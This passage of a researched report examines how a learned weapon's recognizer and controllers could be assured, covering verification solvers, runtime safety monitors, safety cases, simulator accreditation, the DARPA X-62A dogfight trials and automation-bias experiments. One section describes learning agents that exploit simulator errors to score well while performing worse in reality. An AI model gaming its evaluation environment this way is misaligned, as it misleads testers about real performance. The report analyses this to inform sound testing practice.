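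The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers, which use a more complicated design, have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, yet the solver could not settle 75 of their 200 problems. Difficulty depends heavily on how much the inputs may vary. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change, whereas the transformer problems let every pixel change by 1 part in 255, and the designers of the transformer problems had already removed the easy ones. The two transformers also classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and proving that an answer is stable does not show that it is correct.

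For the imagined munition, the bigger problem is that these proofs cover only very small changes. One benchmark checks whether a classifier keeps its answer when a robot's indoor camera moves slightly. Typical limits are a hundredth of a millimeter of movement or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. In Shaya's radar experiments, accuracy fell sharply when the viewing angle changed by 15 degrees, which is 60,000 times the rotation limit. A wire cage over a turret also changes many pixels by far more than any ε in these problems.

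Engineers cannot let X be "all images of tanks" because nobody can write that set down, which is why they need a learned recognizer in the first place. Some researchers instead use a second network to generate the images from a few numbers. In one benchmark, the generator draws a vehicle on a road using one number for its distance and four for its surroundings, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The solver can then check whole ranges of the five numbers. Three tools solved all 21 of these problems in 2025, proving 9 and finding counterexamples to 12. Such a proof covers every picture the generator can draw within those ranges. Someone still has to decide whether the pictures resemble a battlefield, just as an accreditation authority does for a simulation.

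### Errors in the solvers

The solvers are software and can be wrong. One benchmark contains only false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so a correct tool should never prove any of them. In 2025, NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proving 12, and CORA reported proving 18. The benchmark's designers think such results are probably caused by bugs.

Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was built largely by an AI coding assistant that its developers directed over two months. If a weapons program used it, the department's August 2026 software instruction might require developers to treat the verifier's code as unverified. A better safeguard would be for each verifier to produce a proof that a small, separate program could check. Kaulen and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

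Rounding is another problem, because most proofs treat a network as exact mathematics, while processors round their results, and not all in the same way. The 2025 organizers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They counted no wrong answers by a tool called NNV when they checked counterexamples strictly, but 19 when they allowed a tolerance of one-millionth. The 2026 organizers therefore checked every counterexample with fixed versions of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but doesn't make them valid on other systems. A munition's small processor would probably run a compressed version of the model, so a program would have to verify that version, preferably with some margin.

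An official could reasonably give a lot of weight to a checked proof about a small steering controller whose inputs are speeds and distances. A proof about the image recognizer would mainly help her rule out certain subtle attacks on particular images. The objection that formal verification proves the wrong thing is therefore fair for recognition but much less so for steering.

### Runtime monitors

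If engineers cannot prove that a learned controller is safe, they can use runtime assurance to limit what it does. A simpler, verified monitor tracks the system's state and overrides the learned controller when that controller is about to break a safety limit. Runtime assurance also needs a backup controller that engineers can specify and verify in the ordinary way, and a rule for switching between the two controllers.

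The Air Force has used a closely related method on F-16 fighters since 2014. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system continuously predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. Just before recovery becomes impossible, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It overrides a person, who may be unconscious or disoriented, but the principle is the same. The system does not need to identify why the aircraft is heading for the ground. Learned controllers have since flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, within safety limits.

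Consider an uncrewed boat that a learned program steers at 15 m/s toward a boundary it must not cross. The boat can brake at 1.5 m/s², and it takes 0.5 seconds for braking to begin after the monitor gives the order. If v is the speed, t the delay and b the braking, the distance it needs is

d = v·t + v²/(2b) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 1.5) = 7.5 + 75 = 82.5 meters

The monitor hands control to the backup as soon as the distance to the boundary falls to d. The backup then cuts the throttle and applies the brakes. At half the speed, d is only 22.5 meters, so the monitor should recalculate it continuously.

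This calculation doesn't depend on how the learned program works. Its developers could have trained it badly, or an enemy could have poisoned its data, and the boat would still stop in time. But the guarantee does depend on the numbers used in the calculation, such as the braking rate. If a following sea reduces braking to 1 m/s², the boat needs 120 meters to stop. A monitor that intervenes 82.5 meters from the line will then let the boat cross it at about 8.7 m/s and stop 37.5 meters beyond it.

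The engineers also have to assume that the learned program does the worst thing it can during the delay. If it can still accelerate at 1 m/s² for that half second, the original 82.5 meters becomes 87.7. Adding the weaker braking and a possible position error of 5 meters brings the distance to about 133 meters, 61 percent more than the original.

With larger margins, the boat can no longer approach the boundary at full speed, and in a narrow channel the monitor might interrupt the mission constantly. To limit such interruptions, the F-16 system's designers ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing every collision. This is sensible for a crewed fighter, whose pilot usually has a good reason for flying low. With a learned controller, the engineers may prefer to accept more interruptions, especially during early use.

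The backup also needs a safe state to bring the vehicle to. A stopped boat can drift over the boundary on the current, and a munition cannot stop in midair. Its backup might steer it away to circle over an empty area, but the fuel will run out, so the engineers also have to plan where it comes down and make sure the warhead is not armed.

In general, they need to show that the backup can keep the system safe, starting from any state in which it might take over. Formal verification works well with runtime assurance here. Some researchers train a network to mark the states from which a system can remain safe, then use a solver to check the marking across the whole range. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems of this kind, proving six and finding counterexamples to six. The systems had only two to six state variables, but a basic model of the boat has about that many.

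### Limits that a monitor cannot enforce

A monitor could enforce several of the munition's limits by keeping the warhead unarmed within 500 meters of the launcher, preventing attacks outside the assigned area or after the time limit, and blocking dives from untested camera angles. These checks use position, time and attitude, so they work even if the recognizer is poor. But they need reliable navigation. If the enemy feeds the munition false satellite signals, the monitor may enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

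A monitor cannot check whether the object below is a lawful target, because the munition can identify the object only through the recognizer whose reliability is in doubt. If the munition dives at an ambulance inside the assigned area, at a permitted time and from a permitted angle, it breaks none of the limits the monitor checks.

Engineers could add a second recognizer and require both to agree. If each wrongly accepts 1 percent of non-targets and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 in 10,000. But if they share half their errors, both will accept about 1 in 200. Two recognizers trained on similar photographs are likely to share many errors.

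A different kind of sensor would be more useful. With a laser rangefinder and some geometry, ordinary software could calculate a vehicle's length and reject anything as small as a passenger car, though it would still accept an ambulance on a tracked chassis. Such checks are worth having because they reduce mistaken attacks, but they leave the hardest cases to the recognizer.

Supporters of runtime assurance can reply that the boundary itself offers protection. If commanders assign the munition only to areas without civilians, a recognition error will destroy a wrecked truck rather than a family's car. This may be the best argument for approving the munition for some uses, but the protection depends on the commander's information about the area staying correct, and civilians or friendly troops may enter after launch.

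### A safety case for the recognizer

The munition's approval would therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence, each with its own gaps. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Each claim rests on smaller claims, and the smallest rest on test results, analyses or stated assumptions. Military Standard 882E, by contrast, mainly specifies which safety tasks engineers should complete. The licenses that Tate and colleagues propose are close to small safety cases because they include explicit claims and arguments.

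*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) provides templates for such arguments. Its method focuses on supervised learning done before the system enters service, so it fits the munition's recognizer. The method has six stages, and a problem in one can send the developers back to an earlier one.

**Scoping** assigns the recognizer its share of the weapon's safety requirements. One such requirement might be that the munition dives at something other than a valid target on no more than 1 flight in 100. The method assumes this requirement is correct and leaves its justification to the safety case for the whole weapon. If an operator confirms each target, the recognizer's share can be smaller, but Hawkins and colleagues warn engineers to consider automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a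 machine suggests.

**Safety requirements** turn that share into something testers can measure. In the guidance's example, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing, so any box the model draws around a person may be at most 10 percent larger, in each dimension, than the smallest box that would fit. If the munition passes over as many as 200 non-target objects per flight, its recognizer may raise a false alarm on no more than about 1 object in 20,000. If troops later use the munition over a town with 1,000 such objects per flight, it could attack the wrong thing on nearly 5 percent of flights.

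**Data management** requires the developers to specify what the image collection must contain, gather and label the images, and check them against that specification. They must support the claim that the images adequately represent the vehicles, terrain, weather and camouflage the munition will encounter.

In **model learning**, the developers explain their choice of network, loss and settings, and record how the model performed on their own test images.

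**Model verification** calls for testing on images that the developers did not use. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 1 in 20,000, the testers need to run the model on about 60,000 non-target objects without a false alarm. Proofs of local robustness could supplement these tests.

**Model deployment** puts the recognizer into the munition. Testers check that it still works with the real camera and processor, and engineers can cite the runtime monitor as evidence that certain errors will not lead to an attack outside the assigned area.

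The argument is weakest at the data stage because the developers have no images of a future battlefield to compare with their collection. Later stages cannot correct this. If the verification images come from the same test ranges as the training images, the recognizer can pass all 60,000 trials and still fail in a new landscape, much as Shaya's radar network did.

The figure of 1 flight in 100 is also hard to defend. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that engineers can derive acceptable risk from a comparable existing system, from standards, or from the views of people who know the setting. No standard gives an acceptable rate of mistaken attacks, and the services may not know how often soldiers with comparable weapons attack the wrong target. Someone with the authority to accept the risk must choose the number, and the safety case should name that person.

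Critics of safety cases point out that the people who write them usually want the system approved, and so look for evidence in its favor. In 2009, an official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found a similar problem in the safety case for a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had missed the danger, in part because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

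Defenders of safety cases can answer that a written argument at least gives a skeptic specific claims to challenge, which a stack of test reports does not. This helps only if someone does challenge them, so a program could pay an independent team to look for false assumptions and publish its objections alongside the case. A safety case would also help with the department's divided approvals, because the safety, cybersecurity and senior reviewers could all see how their parts of the evidence bear on the same recognizer.

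### Civil aviation's cautious start

Civil aviation has spent years working on a shared standard for this kind of argument. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE formed a joint committee, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why engineers cannot reliably apply the existing standards to AI. One of its main concerns is the loss of traceability.

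The standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. According to a committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only supervised learning in models that do not adapt in service. Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The first edition also excludes levels A and B. Level C, the highest it covers, is generally for failures that reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload but should not kill anyone.

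The committee limits criticality to protect aircraft from what engineers do not yet understand about a new technology. It requires a frozen model so that certifiers can pass or fail the deployed component as they would ordinary software. The objectives become more demanding as the consequences of failure grow, and existing standards still apply to the rest of the aircraft. The first edition excludes information security and human factors, and leaves reinforcement learning for the second.

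Even this modest scope has taken longer than the committee planned. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited outside comments from August 1 until mid-September. The committee was aiming for publication in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026, and no edition had been published by early December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require has a target of June 2027.

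The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first rules for AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a move toward separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

The munition's recognizer would meet two of the first edition's conditions, because its developers would use supervised learning and could freeze the model before launch. It would fail the third because its mistakes can kill people. The department does not have to follow a civil standard for its weapons, and it could justify accepting a higher failure rate than for an airliner because troops may face greater danger if they have to fight without the munition. That danger would not make the failure rate any easier to establish, however, and the civil committee has an easier problem because its standard leaves deliberate attacks on the software for later.

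The department could still adopt the committee's order of work by first using learned recognizers where an error wastes time, such as in sorting reconnaissance images for an analyst, and recording how often they are wrong in service. This would give later programs operating data, although these recognizers would face fewer deliberate attempts to deceive them than a weapon would. A service that needs the munition this year would probably find this too slow.

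## Simulation and live trials

A service that needs the munition this year can test it much faster in a simulator than over a range. If one simulated flight takes 10 minutes, 1,000 computers can complete 144,000 flights a day. At that rate, the earlier plan of 299 flawless flights in each of 1,024 conditions would take about two days. Testers could also simulate flights over ambulances and friendly troops without endangering anyone.

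But these flights take place over simulated ground, and running more of them does not correct errors in the simulation. Suppose the munition fails on 3 percent of real flights but only 1 percent of simulated ones, because the simulator draws shadows too softly. After a million runs, the testers would put the failure rate between 0.98 and 1.02 percent, far below the true 3 percent. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), therefore requires estimates of systematic uncertainty, such as the error caused by the shadows, as well as the statistical uncertainty that more runs reduce.

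### Accrediting the simulator

A simulator can be useful for research and still be too crude to accredit in support of a fielding decision. Tunnel, an F-16 simulator described in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), is an example. It has fewer than 300 lines of code and models the aircraft's flight with 13 equations. A learned agent, a program that observes its situation and chooses actions, has to fly the aircraft about 1.5 nautical miles down a corridor four wingspans wide. Search, an Air Force test pilot, used Tunnel in a week-long comparison of training methods and sensor layouts.

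DoD Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), ties each accreditation to a stated use and divides the authority to validate what the simulator represents. The Defense Intelligence Agency, rather than the munition's contractor, has the final say on whether simulated foreign forces are accurate enough. Each service has the final say for its own forces, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency leads on terrain.

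For operational testing, the service's operational test agency accredits the simulator. It must set the criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. A manager responsible for the simulator then plans the comparison with live data. If the program is on DOT&E's oversight list, the agency must accredit the simulator before the runs that count toward the evaluation, unless DOT&E grants a waiver.

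The comparison works best with measurements more detailed than success or failure. A munition that fails 3 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of completing 30 live flights without a failure, so those flights might well miss the simulator's error. Testers could instead compare the distance at which the recognizer first identifies a tank. If the differences between live and simulated distances have a standard deviation of 100 meters over 25 flights, testers can estimate the simulator's average error to within about 41 meters. They have to match the live and simulated conditions, and under the manual they may not validate the simulator with data that its builders used to create or fit it.

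Testers will have no live data for some conditions. The manual allows them to extrapolate from physical laws if they quantify the uncertainty, but warns that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation in that part of the operating envelope. Extrapolation is reasonable for the munition's glide path, which follows aerodynamics, but not for its recognizer.

### Agents that exploit the simulator

An agent that learns inside a simulator creates a further problem, because training rewards it for exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Let π be a policy, the agent's way of choosing actions. Its score in the simulator is

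S(π) = R(π) + E(π)

where R is how well the policy would really perform and E is the simulator's error for that policy. Training searches for the highest S, so it favors policies for which the simulator is too generous. Suppose one dogfighting tactic wins 70 percent of the time in reality and in the simulator. Another wins 50 percent in reality, but the simulator overstates the accuracy of head-on gunfire and gives it 80. Training will choose the worse tactic, and a test in the same simulator will report 80 percent.

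A simulator can pass a comparison with live data and still mislead testers if the live flights never included head-on gunfire. Retraining may take the agent into conditions that nobody checked. The accreditation authority should ask where the retrained agent flies and what it does there, as well as whether the simulator has changed.

Manual 5000.102 has no rule against testing an agent in the simulator that trained it. A sensible precaution would be to hold back a second simulator built by a different team, much as operational testers hold back their own images. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems also lists automatic domain randomization, in which software varies features such as drag, sensor delay and lighting during training so that the agent cannot depend on one exact value. The software cannot vary features that the simulator's builders left out.

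### The X-62A from simulator to dogfight

The best public test of the step from simulation to flight is DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, which began in 2019. Its test problem was the dogfight, in which aircraft fight within sight of each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent entered in the program's opening competition, which was held entirely in simulation. The agent switched between several learned policies, each specialized for part of a fight. Teams practiced against DARPA's agents, one another's agents and expert pilots. In August 2020, the competition's winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot flying in a simulator.

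DARPA had planned to fly small-scale aircraft next but went straight to a full-size jet, which saved a year or more, according to its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The jet was the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Before flying, the agents ran in simulation, first with software alone and then with hardware connected. A Lockheed Martin engineer explained in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that, in flight, the agents sent commands as if to a simulated model of the jet. This probably made the move to flight easier than it would be for an aircraft that cannot adjust its handling to match a model.

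In December 2022, AI agents from four developers flew the X-62A, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights with AI agents that month, across ACE and one of its own programs. DARPA reported no major issues but some differences from the simulated results. *Autonomy for the World*, an account by the developer Shield AI, describes a problem that pilots found in live flight. The company's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, so engineers added a distance-dependent limit on closing speed and retrained the agent. The company reports an immediate improvement in precision and safety but gives no figures.

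The X-62A flew 21 times for ACE between December 2022 and September 2023, over three test periods. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an Air Force account, reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software, nearly 5,000 per flight on average. That pace is fast, but the number of changed lines is a poor measure of how much a learned agent changed.

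In September 2023, the agents flew against a crewed F-16. The team started with defensive maneuvers, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

The team could tolerate such frequent changes because it left the aircraft's older protection alone. According to The Air Current, a system proven in the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controls, stabilizes the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called every test "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. He was judging the agents together with the protection system and safety pilot, and he called the agents themselves "completely unproven robots".

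### Results and omissions

Kohler reports that safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, and the program recorded no violations of the training rules that keep mock combat safe. These are good results, but the published accounts do not give how often the automatic safety system took control. An agent that repeatedly reached a limit and lost control to that system would be much less trustworthy than one that stayed well within its limits, even if no pilot ever disengaged it.

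Officials also withheld the number of wins and losses on national security grounds, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Ryan Hefron, then ACE's program manager, argued that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the tests. That is a fair defense for a research program meant to learn how to fly such agents safely. But an official deciding whether to send an agent into combat would need to know the win rate and the starting positions and rules used in the tests.

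The agents also had an easier job than a pilot in a real fight. Search explains that they received the opponent's state directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors might deliver megabits of data per second. The agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, so ACE did test whether a learned agent could turn good information into aggressive flying, but not whether it could find an enemy through a noisy radar or an infrared camera that loses its target against the sky.

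Even the safety results would support only a modest statistical claim. If one unchanged agent had made all 21 flights without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 13 percent per flight, at 95 percent confidence, and no single version made all 21. When the results came out in 2024, James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, acknowledged that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems, but said the team had created a pathway for others to follow. Both statements are reasonable if "pathway" means a way to conduct experiments safely.

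### Live sensors and deliberate misuse

Work on the X-62A has since addressed some of these gaps. In April 2026, in the HAVE HEAT program, an agent steered it toward another aircraft using live data from an infrared sensor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports Lockheed Martin's count of 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights. Even if no attempts failed, the failure rate could be as high as 10.5 percent, and intercepts on the same flight are not fully independent. The result still matters because the agent had to rely on an onboard sensor instead of being given the target's position.

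Lockheed makes a broader claim for a different agent, which learned to evade missiles. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes the company as saying that more than 100 test points demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". A test point is one planned maneuver or set of conditions, so a single flight can include many. An accreditation authority would need to know how often the aircraft would have survived and how closely the flights matched the simulator's predictions, neither of which can be inferred from the number of test points.

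Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested the aircraft's limits more directly in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. Their software gradually blends a pilot's commands with a recovery maneuver as the jet nears a limit on altitude, g-force or location. Over five flights, it kept the X-62A within its limits in all 14 scenarios, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed those limits. These tests are better evidence about a safety limit than any number of flights by a cautious agent that never approaches it. But a person was flying, and a learned agent might send rapid or strange commands that no pilot would try.

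### Collaborative Combat Aircraft and an uncrewed ship

The Air Force wants to use this kind of autonomy in Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. First flights mainly check that a new aircraft can take off, fly under control and land, and neither of these tested a decision to use a weapon.

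Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the future aircraft as semi-autonomous because they will maneuver on their own but take direction from crewed fighters. Under Directive 3000.09, a jet could fly itself for the whole mission and still be a semi-autonomous weapon, as long as a pilot chooses each target. Testers would then need evidence that a smooth landing does not provide: that the pilot receives an accurate picture from the jet's sensors, that the jet attacks only what the pilot selected, and that it does something safe if the radio link fails.

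The Air Force is also converting six F-16s into test aircraft under its VENOM program. It reportedly plans to feed the agents data from the jets' operational sensors, which would make VENOM's tests closer to combat conditions than ACE's were.

DARPA's Defiant, a 180-foot ship with no accommodation for a crew, began sea trials in 2025. The project is meant mainly to test whether a ship can navigate and keep its machinery running for long periods with nobody aboard to repair it. A successful voyage would be evidence of endurance and safe navigation, but it would not help an official decide whether a learned recognizer on an armed ship could distinguish a missile boat from a trawler.

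### Testing by task

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends breaking both the mission and the system into parts, so that testers can tell which of these abilities a trial has covered. It describes autonomy as a loop in which a system observes, orients itself, decides and acts. ACE mostly tested the last two steps, and HAVE HEAT added observation. For the munition, testers might divide the mission this way:

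| Task | What testers measure | Where they start |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the search area | Distance off course, with and without satellite navigation | Simulator |
| Search the area | Share of the ground that the camera covers | Simulator |
| Recognize a target | Missed targets and false alarms, by angle and terrain | Recorded images |
| Attack | Distance between the aim point and the impact | Flights without a live warhead |
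| Break off | Time and distance needed to abandon a dive | Simulator |

If the munition succeeds at each task 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, it will succeed at all five only 77 percent of the time. The true figure may be lower, because an error in one task can cause another to fail. A munition that arrives slightly off course may view its target from an angle at which the recognizer performs poorly. Testers therefore have to test the tasks together by flying complete missions.

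The testers work in rounds. Before each live flight, they record what the simulator predicts. Afterward, they compare the prediction with the result, correct the simulator or the munition, and repeat any earlier tests that the correction might have affected. Recording the prediction first matters because an engineer who adjusts the simulator after every flight can make it match all past flights without making it any better at predicting the next one.

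The guidebook's third method, cognitive instrumentation, is the kind of internal recording that Sparrow and colleagues call for. The munition could store the camera image, the recognizer's scores, the action it chose and the model version for each moment of a flight. Suppose that during a flight the munition attacks a truck it ignored in simulation. Engineers can replay the recorded images through the same model in the laboratory. If the model chooses the truck again, the simulator probably drew the truck or its surroundings wrongly. If not, engineers should suspect the munition's processor or the timing of its data.

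Recording works less well for an agent that turns observations directly into stick movements. Engineers can save thousands of its internal numbers, but these may not include a list of options or reasons. They can still replay the flight, change one input at a time and see when the agent's choice changes.

### Applying range results to war

Live trials test things that a simulator may get wrong, such as control delays, vibration and sensor noise. They also show whether the simulator's predictions hold in the conditions tested, but they cannot cover many dangerous situations. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey of systems that keep aircraft apart, explains that developmental flights use a small number of scripted encounters in which the aircraft can always stay safely separated. These flights are meant to provide engineering data, and developers do not expect them to prove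 that a system meets rigorous safety requirements.

A safety pilot makes it possible to fly an unproven agent, but the results then reflect both the agent and its safeguards. If the pilot takes over, the test doesn't show whether the agent would have recovered, so testers should count the takeover as a failure unless they have good evidence otherwise. An uncrewed aircraft could keep the X-62A's automatic limits, but it would need a verified backup controller to take over instead of a pilot.

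A familiar range removes other difficulties because testers know the terrain, can usually wait for suitable weather and can keep satellite navigation working. A trial at Edwards Air Force Base in the California desert is fairly good evidence of how well an agent controls the aircraft, since aerodynamics is much the same elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of how well a system recognizes objects on the ground, since Shaya's radar networks lost most of their accuracy when the scene changed.

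The opponent in ACE's 2023 dogfights was a human pilot who could make independent decisions, which made the fights harder than a fully scripted encounter. But the pilot followed training rules, and the agent received the other jet's position and movements. An enemy would try to hide that information and would have no reason to keep a safe distance. Enemies could also study earlier encounters and look for a maneuver that makes the agent respond badly.

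Trials could include some adaptation by opponents. Testers could freeze the agent, let opposing pilots practice against it in a simulator for several weeks, and reward them for finding ways to defeat it. The pilots could then use their most effective tactics in live flights, within the safety rules and for a number of attempts fixed in advance. The agent would probably do worse than in a less adversarial trial, so a program manager close to a fielding decision has little reason to ask for this kind of test, and DOT&E may have to demand it.

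## Experiments on how people trust and rely on automation

The X-62A carried a safety pilot who could take over from the learned agent, and requiring an operator to confirm each target could give the imagined munition a similar safeguard. Under Military Standard 882E, adding that operator could also reduce the engineering work required on the recognizer. Both safeguards depend on a person noticing when the machine is wrong, and researchers have tested how well people do this.

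### Overreliance, underreliance and calibration

An operator overrelies on a machine if she follows it when she would do better on her own. She underrelies on it if she ignores it when it would do better than she would. Researchers call the first tendency automation bias and the second algorithm aversion. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a conference presentation, borrows a test for both from the researchers Okamura and Yamada. P_auto is the chance that the machine does a task correctly, P_man is the chance that the operator would do it correctly by hand, and P_trust is her estimate of P_auto:

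overtrust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

undertrust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Suppose the munition's operator can identify 85 percent of vehicles correctly without help, and believes the recognizer is right 90 percent of the time. In familiar desert it is right 95 percent of the time, so she should rely on it, even though her estimate is a little low. From an unfamiliar angle it is right only 25 percent of the time, and the same belief leads her to overtrust it. To calibrate her trust, she needs to know how the recognizer's reliability changes with conditions, which she can't learn from a single accuracy figure.

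An operator can estimate the recognizer's reliability correctly and still approve most of its mistakes. If 90 of every 100 alarms are correct and she accepts 90 at random, her acceptance rate matches the recognizer's reliability, but on average she approves 9 of its 10 mistakes. An approving official therefore also needs to know what share of the false alarms the operator stops and what share of the correct ones she blocks.

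### Questionnaires, behavior and physiological signs

The easiest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire, which may cover people's general willingness to trust technology or their trust in the system they have just used. Researchers can also record behavior, such as how often people hand a task to the machine, accept its recommendations or override it. Physiological measures include heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements.

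*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, compared aviators' answers to trust questionnaires with their use of automation. Seventeen active-duty military aviators did several simulated flying tasks at once over four trials. They could use automation for four of the tasks, and it was either 70 or 90 percent reliable. Aviators who reported more general trust in technology also reported more trust in this automation, but neither questionnaire predicted how much they used it.

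With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest relationship between questionnaire scores and behavior. Still, a program that cites high scores as evidence of sound reliance would have to explain why they should predict behavior when they did not here. Even if the scores did predict behavior, a high score could still mean overtrust, because an operator who believes everything the recognizer reports will rate it highly.

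Ranes and colleagues left out physiological measures because the ones suitable for aviation track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. A pilot's heart may race in a dogfight whether or not he trusts the autopilot. His gaze is more informative, but he might check the autopilot often either because he distrusts it or because the maneuver is dangerous.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tried to combine such signs in live flight. Nine pilots took part in nine dogfight scenarios, each managing a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled the aircraft. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how they divided their gaze, and their mental workload. They checked these signs against questionnaires, an uncertain standard if questionnaires don't predict use.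 They acknowledge that future work must still sort the measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, which requires knowing both what the pilot was doing and how well the agent was performing at each moment.

### Experiments on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in national security decisions. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the department's autonomous weapons policy in 2022, and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

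In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was correct. With AI advice, the estimated chance that a respondent changed her answer, in percent, was:

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At its peak | At the highest level |
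|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19 | 29 | 22 |
| Knowledge | 22 | 25 | 16 |
| Experience | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| All three combined | 20 | 25 | 16 |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as showing that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know more become selective. This is plausible, but the table includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so it measures reliance rather than bias. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The right-hand column is also based on few people, at least for knowledge, since only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

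A later experiment comes closer to measuring bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The bias analysis uses only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the AI's advice against the visible features. When that advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes toward AI.

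The difference is large, but its cause is unclear. The two groups answered three years apart, during which AI chatbots became common, and the cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the civilians. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which gives little support to the idea that lessons about AI explain the difference. Kahn and colleagues think military training probably helped but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

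They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as civilians did, in 44 and 45 percent of rounds, but their counts cast doubt on these figures. They say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, this should leave about 260 of the cadets' easier rounds, but the count is 516, roughly the number in which the AI gave any advice. If that count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer, cadets who kept that answer were scored as rejecting advice. The results on wrong advice are more reliable, because respondents had to change their answer to be scored as following it.

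Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. For civilians, the description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, but the description had no bearing on whether the advice was correct, so the cadets showed a willingness to believe claims about testing. If an approval overstates how thoroughly a weapon has been tested, soldiers who respond as the cadets did may rely on it too much.

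### Influences on reliance

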